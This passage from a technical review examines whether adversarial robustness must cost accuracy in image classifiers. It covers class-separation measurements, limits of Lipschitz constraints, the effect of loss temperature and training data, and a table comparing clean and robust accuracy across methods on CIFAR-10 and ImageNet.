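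Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the number of images grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. This fits the idea that a penalty helps most when the data don't determine the function well.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) surveyed 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate models were less robust. On its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ size of a successful attack falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The curve reaches zero at 86% accuracy, so it cannot be a general law. A correlation among existing models also doesn't show that a model designed for robustness would have to lose accuracy.

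### How far apart the classes are

The opposing argument starts from the distances between images. If two images with different labels were within 2ε of each other, an attacker could move both to a point between them, and no classifier could get both right. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

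| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They left out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. Every remaining distance is more than 2ε.

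Yang and colleagues then proved that a smooth, accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to class } i}{r}$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. At an image of class i, fᵢ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by a distance of r changes each value by at most 1, so no other class can take the lead. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

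The result is similar for ℓ2 attacks. Half the distance between the closest training images with different labels is 1.37 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on CIFAR-100, and a classifier could label every training image correctly under any smaller perturbation. Both values are well above the common benchmark radius of 0.141.

Most images are further from other classes than the two closest images of different classes are from each other. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) report in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in ℓ2 distance, and at least 0.392 in ℓ∞ distance.

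Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in these image tasks. They object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' construction aren't separated, because the strong feature is noisy and the normal distributions of the weak features overlap. The attacker in that construction also needs a budget large enough to move the weak features from one class's mean to the other's. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack budget is only about a seventh of the distance between the closest images with different labels.

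### Why existence is not enough

A separated sample can easily come from a distribution that isn't separated, especially in high dimensions. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the construction above with 10,000 weak features. Two examples almost always differ a lot in at least one feature, so the closest pair with different labels is almost certain to be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues' theorem then gives a function that classifies all 50,000 examples correctly and robustly. On new examples, however, the 19δ bound still limits every classifier.

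The measurements on image datasets don't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets and not the underlying distributions, but they still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets.

Even if a suitable function exists for the whole distribution, training has to find it from a limited number of images. Huster and colleagues prove existence by constructing a function with a cone at each training point, pointing up for one class and down for the other. Each cone reaches zero at a distance of c/2, where c is the distance between the classes. Farther than that from every training point, the function is zero and predicts neither class. Huster and colleagues note that this function would probably generalise poorly.

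Yang and colleagues also trained networks and measured how fast their outputs changed near the test images. For each image, they searched within the perturbation budget for the largest ratio of the ℓ1 change in the outputs to the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, then averaged these ratios over the images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.031. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, with a weight β. Dropout randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting.

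| Training | Clean: training images | Clean: test images | Robust: training images | Robust: test images | Average local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8.1 |

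The adversarially trained network is both accurate and robust on the training images, but on the test images its robust accuracy is 50 points lower and its clean accuracy 16 points lower. The network can therefore combine the two properties, but it generalises poorly. Dropout reduced the gap between training and test accuracy for TRADES and slightly raised both clean and robust test accuracy. For ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

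Smoothness alone doesn't explain the robust accuracies. The gradient penalty gave nearly the same local Lipschitz constant as adversarial training but only half the robust accuracy. To be robust, a network also needs large margins, which the local Lipschitz constant doesn't measure.

The drop in clean accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On MNIST, the larger of two networks had a clean accuracy of 99.51% with ordinary training and 99.59% with TRADES, which gave a robust accuracy of 98.73%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10 and three on Restricted ImageNet. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are about seven times the perturbation budget apart, so this separation doesn't predict the drop. How hard the classes are to learn from the available images probably matters more.

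### Whether Lipschitz limits make networks too weak

Huster and colleagues raised a separate objection, arguing that limiting the product of a ReLU network's layer norms prevents the network from representing many functions whose true Lipschitz constant is small, such as the absolute value in the earlier example. They proved a general limit for the ℓ∞ norm.

Their theorem uses the total variation of the slope instead of the function. The slope is that of a network's output along a straight line, where each unit step has ℓ∞ length 1. If the product of the layer norms is at most k, the sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most 2k. For the absolute value, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so 4 ≤ 2k and k is at least 2.

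The bound gets worse for functions that oscillate. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a sum of 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so k must be at least 10. Its true Lipschitz constant is still 1, so certificates based on k would be at most a tenth as large as they could be.

Huster and colleagues saw signs of this limitation when they penalised the product of the norms in small MNIST networks. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region, but a stronger one reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting. The sorting activations described earlier avoid this limitation because they can represent the absolute value with a bound of exactly 1.

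Another objection applies to any limit on the true Lipschitz constant. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) notes that, for ℓ∞ distances, a global limit below about 4 would prevent the training error from reaching zero. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' measurements, since if outputs must differ by 1 between two CIFAR-10 images 0.212 apart, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 4.7.

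Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, reply that classification only requires the correct class to have the highest score, not outputs of exactly 0 and 1. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that makes the same predictions, so accuracy and true robustness don't change. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them.

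Rescaling doesn't improve the certificates, though, and a 1-Lipschitz network that memorises random labels may have margins close to zero. The Lipschitz limit allows any decision boundary, but large certificates also require the boundary to be far from the data.

### The loss function sets the trade-off

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss function. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, they use

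$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big)$$

The factor τ multiplies the score, so it is the inverse of the temperature t used earlier. It is usually set to 1. τ matters little for an unconstrained network, whose scores can grow without limit, but a 1-Lipschitz network has limited slope, and τ determines how training distributes it.

Suppose 90% of the data lie at x = 0 with label +1, and 10% lie at x = 1 with label −1. If f(0) = a, then f(1) can be no lower than a − 1. Minimising the average loss over a gives:

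| τ | f(0) | f(1) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.3 | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At τ = 1, the loss keeps rewarding a larger margin for the majority, even though this misclassifies the whole minority. For any τ above ln 17 (about 2.8), the classifier gets both groups right. The groups are only 1 apart, so a perfect classifier cannot have a radius above 0.5 for both. The choice of radius creates the conflict in this example, because certifying the majority at a radius of 1 means misclassifying the minority. The value of τ determines whether the loss favours a larger radius for the majority or correct classification of the minority.

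As the loss parameter τ tends to zero, training maximises the average margin, with the margins of misclassified points counting as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap. As τ grows, the network behaves more like an unconstrained one, including in its tendency to overfit. With a well-chosen τ, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout.

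They also prove that the number of examples needed to learn a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a given margin doesn't depend on the size of the network, and infer that very large networks would not risk overfitting. The overfitting that Hu and colleagues reported in their larger LipNeXt suggests that this inference is too optimistic.

### More training data

If the main obstacle is learning a robust classifier from limited data, more data should raise clean and robust accuracy together. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points.

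At this rate, raising the best LipNeXt trained without extra data from 73.2% to 90% would take between three and four doublings, or about half a million real images. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because certified accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as the dataset grew, so the gains should shrink near the top. On CIFAR-100, the curve was nearly flat for small datasets and then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images.

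Prach and Lampert also found that a convolutional architecture gave robust classifiers little advantage. Convolutions build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image, which helps ordinary networks learn from fewer examples. If robust networks benefit less from this assumption, they have to learn more from the data.

Generated images can partly replace real ones. On CIFAR-10, they raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points, about as much as one and a half doublings of real data would. Its clean accuracy also rose, so the original network was not at a limit where one kind of accuracy can improve only if the other falls. Such a limit could still exist at higher accuracies.

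Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reported 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, after training with 300 million generated images. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, so more data may not close the gap completely. Larger datasets also need larger networks, because under the law of robustness the network size needed to fit noisy labels smoothly grows with the number of images.

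### Clean and robust accuracy side by side

The table below summarises the main approaches. Rows with the same letter use the same dataset, budget and test. Comparing rows with different letters can mislead, because the budgets differ greatly in size. Measured in ℓ2 distance, a full ℓ∞ perturbation at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is twelve times the certified radius of 36/255, and one at 4/255 on ImageNet, with images 224 pixels a side, is 43 times that radius. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper estimate.

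Accuracy also depends on how the penalty is implemented. At the same ℓ∞ budget, models trained with a gradient penalty had 81% clean and 21% robust accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests, but 91% and 41% in Finlay and Oberman's. Yang and colleagues were not trying to get the best performance from each method, so their comparison probably understates what a gradient penalty can do.

| Group | Training method | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust or certified accuracy | Dataset, budget and test |
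|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | Yang and colleagues | 93.8% | 0.0% | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, 10-step PGD |
| A | Gradient penalty | Yang and colleagues | 80.7% | 21.3% | Same |
| A | Adversarial | Yang and colleagues | 83.5% | 43.5% | Same |
| A | TRADES with dropout | Yang and colleagues | 84.7% | 52.3% | Same |
| B | Ordinary | Finlay and Oberman | 95.6% | 1.1% | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, four attacks |
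| B | Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | Finlay and Oberman | 91.0% | 41.3% | Same |
| B | Adversarial, 7-step PGD | Finlay and Oberman | 83.7% | 54.0% | Same |
| C | One-step adversarial, random start | Wong and colleagues | 83.8% | 46.1% | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, 50-step PGD with restarts |
| C | Adversarial, 7-step PGD | Wong and colleagues | 82.5% | 50.7% | Same |
| D | Adversarial | Araujo and colleagues | 86.4% | 42.6% | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, 200-step PGD with restarts |
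| D | Adversarial with layer-norm penalty | Araujo and colleagues | 80.8% | 45.7% | Same |
| E | Ordinary | Finlay and colleagues | 95.9% | 46.0% | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.1, PGD |
| E | Total variation and Lipschitz terms | Finlay and colleagues | 95.9% | 87.5% | Same |
| F | Lipschitz-bounded, BRONet | Lai and colleagues | 81.6% | 70.6% | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255, certified |
| F | Lipschitz-bounded, LipNeXt | Hu and colleagues | 85.0% | 73.2% | Same |
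| F | LipNeXt with generated images | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% | Same |
| G | Ordinary | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 84.2% | 0.0% | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, AutoAttack |
| G | Gradient penalty | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 77.8% | 51.6% | Same |
| G | Adversarial, 3-step PGD | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 77.2% | 56.1% | Same |
| H | Lipschitz-bounded, LipNeXt | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% | ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255, certified |
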